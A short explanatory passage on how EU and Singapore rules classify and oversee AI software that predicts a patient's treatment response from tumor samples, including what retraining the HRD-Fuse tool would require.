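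In the European Union, software that predicts a patient's response to treatment from a tumor sample falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. The regulation puts companion diagnostics in class C, the second-highest of its four risk classes. An independent body has to assess such a test and consult a medicines regulator before the developer can sell it. Under certain conditions, hospitals can use tests they make themselves.

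Singapore's Health Sciences Authority also regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. It uses four risk classes, and tests that select patients for a treatment generally fall in the second-highest. In its guidelines, it asks developers of AI software to describe the training data and the model's performance, and to control later changes. If Pitt's team retrained HRD-Fuse on data from new patients after approval, the team would need to show that the new version still worked.
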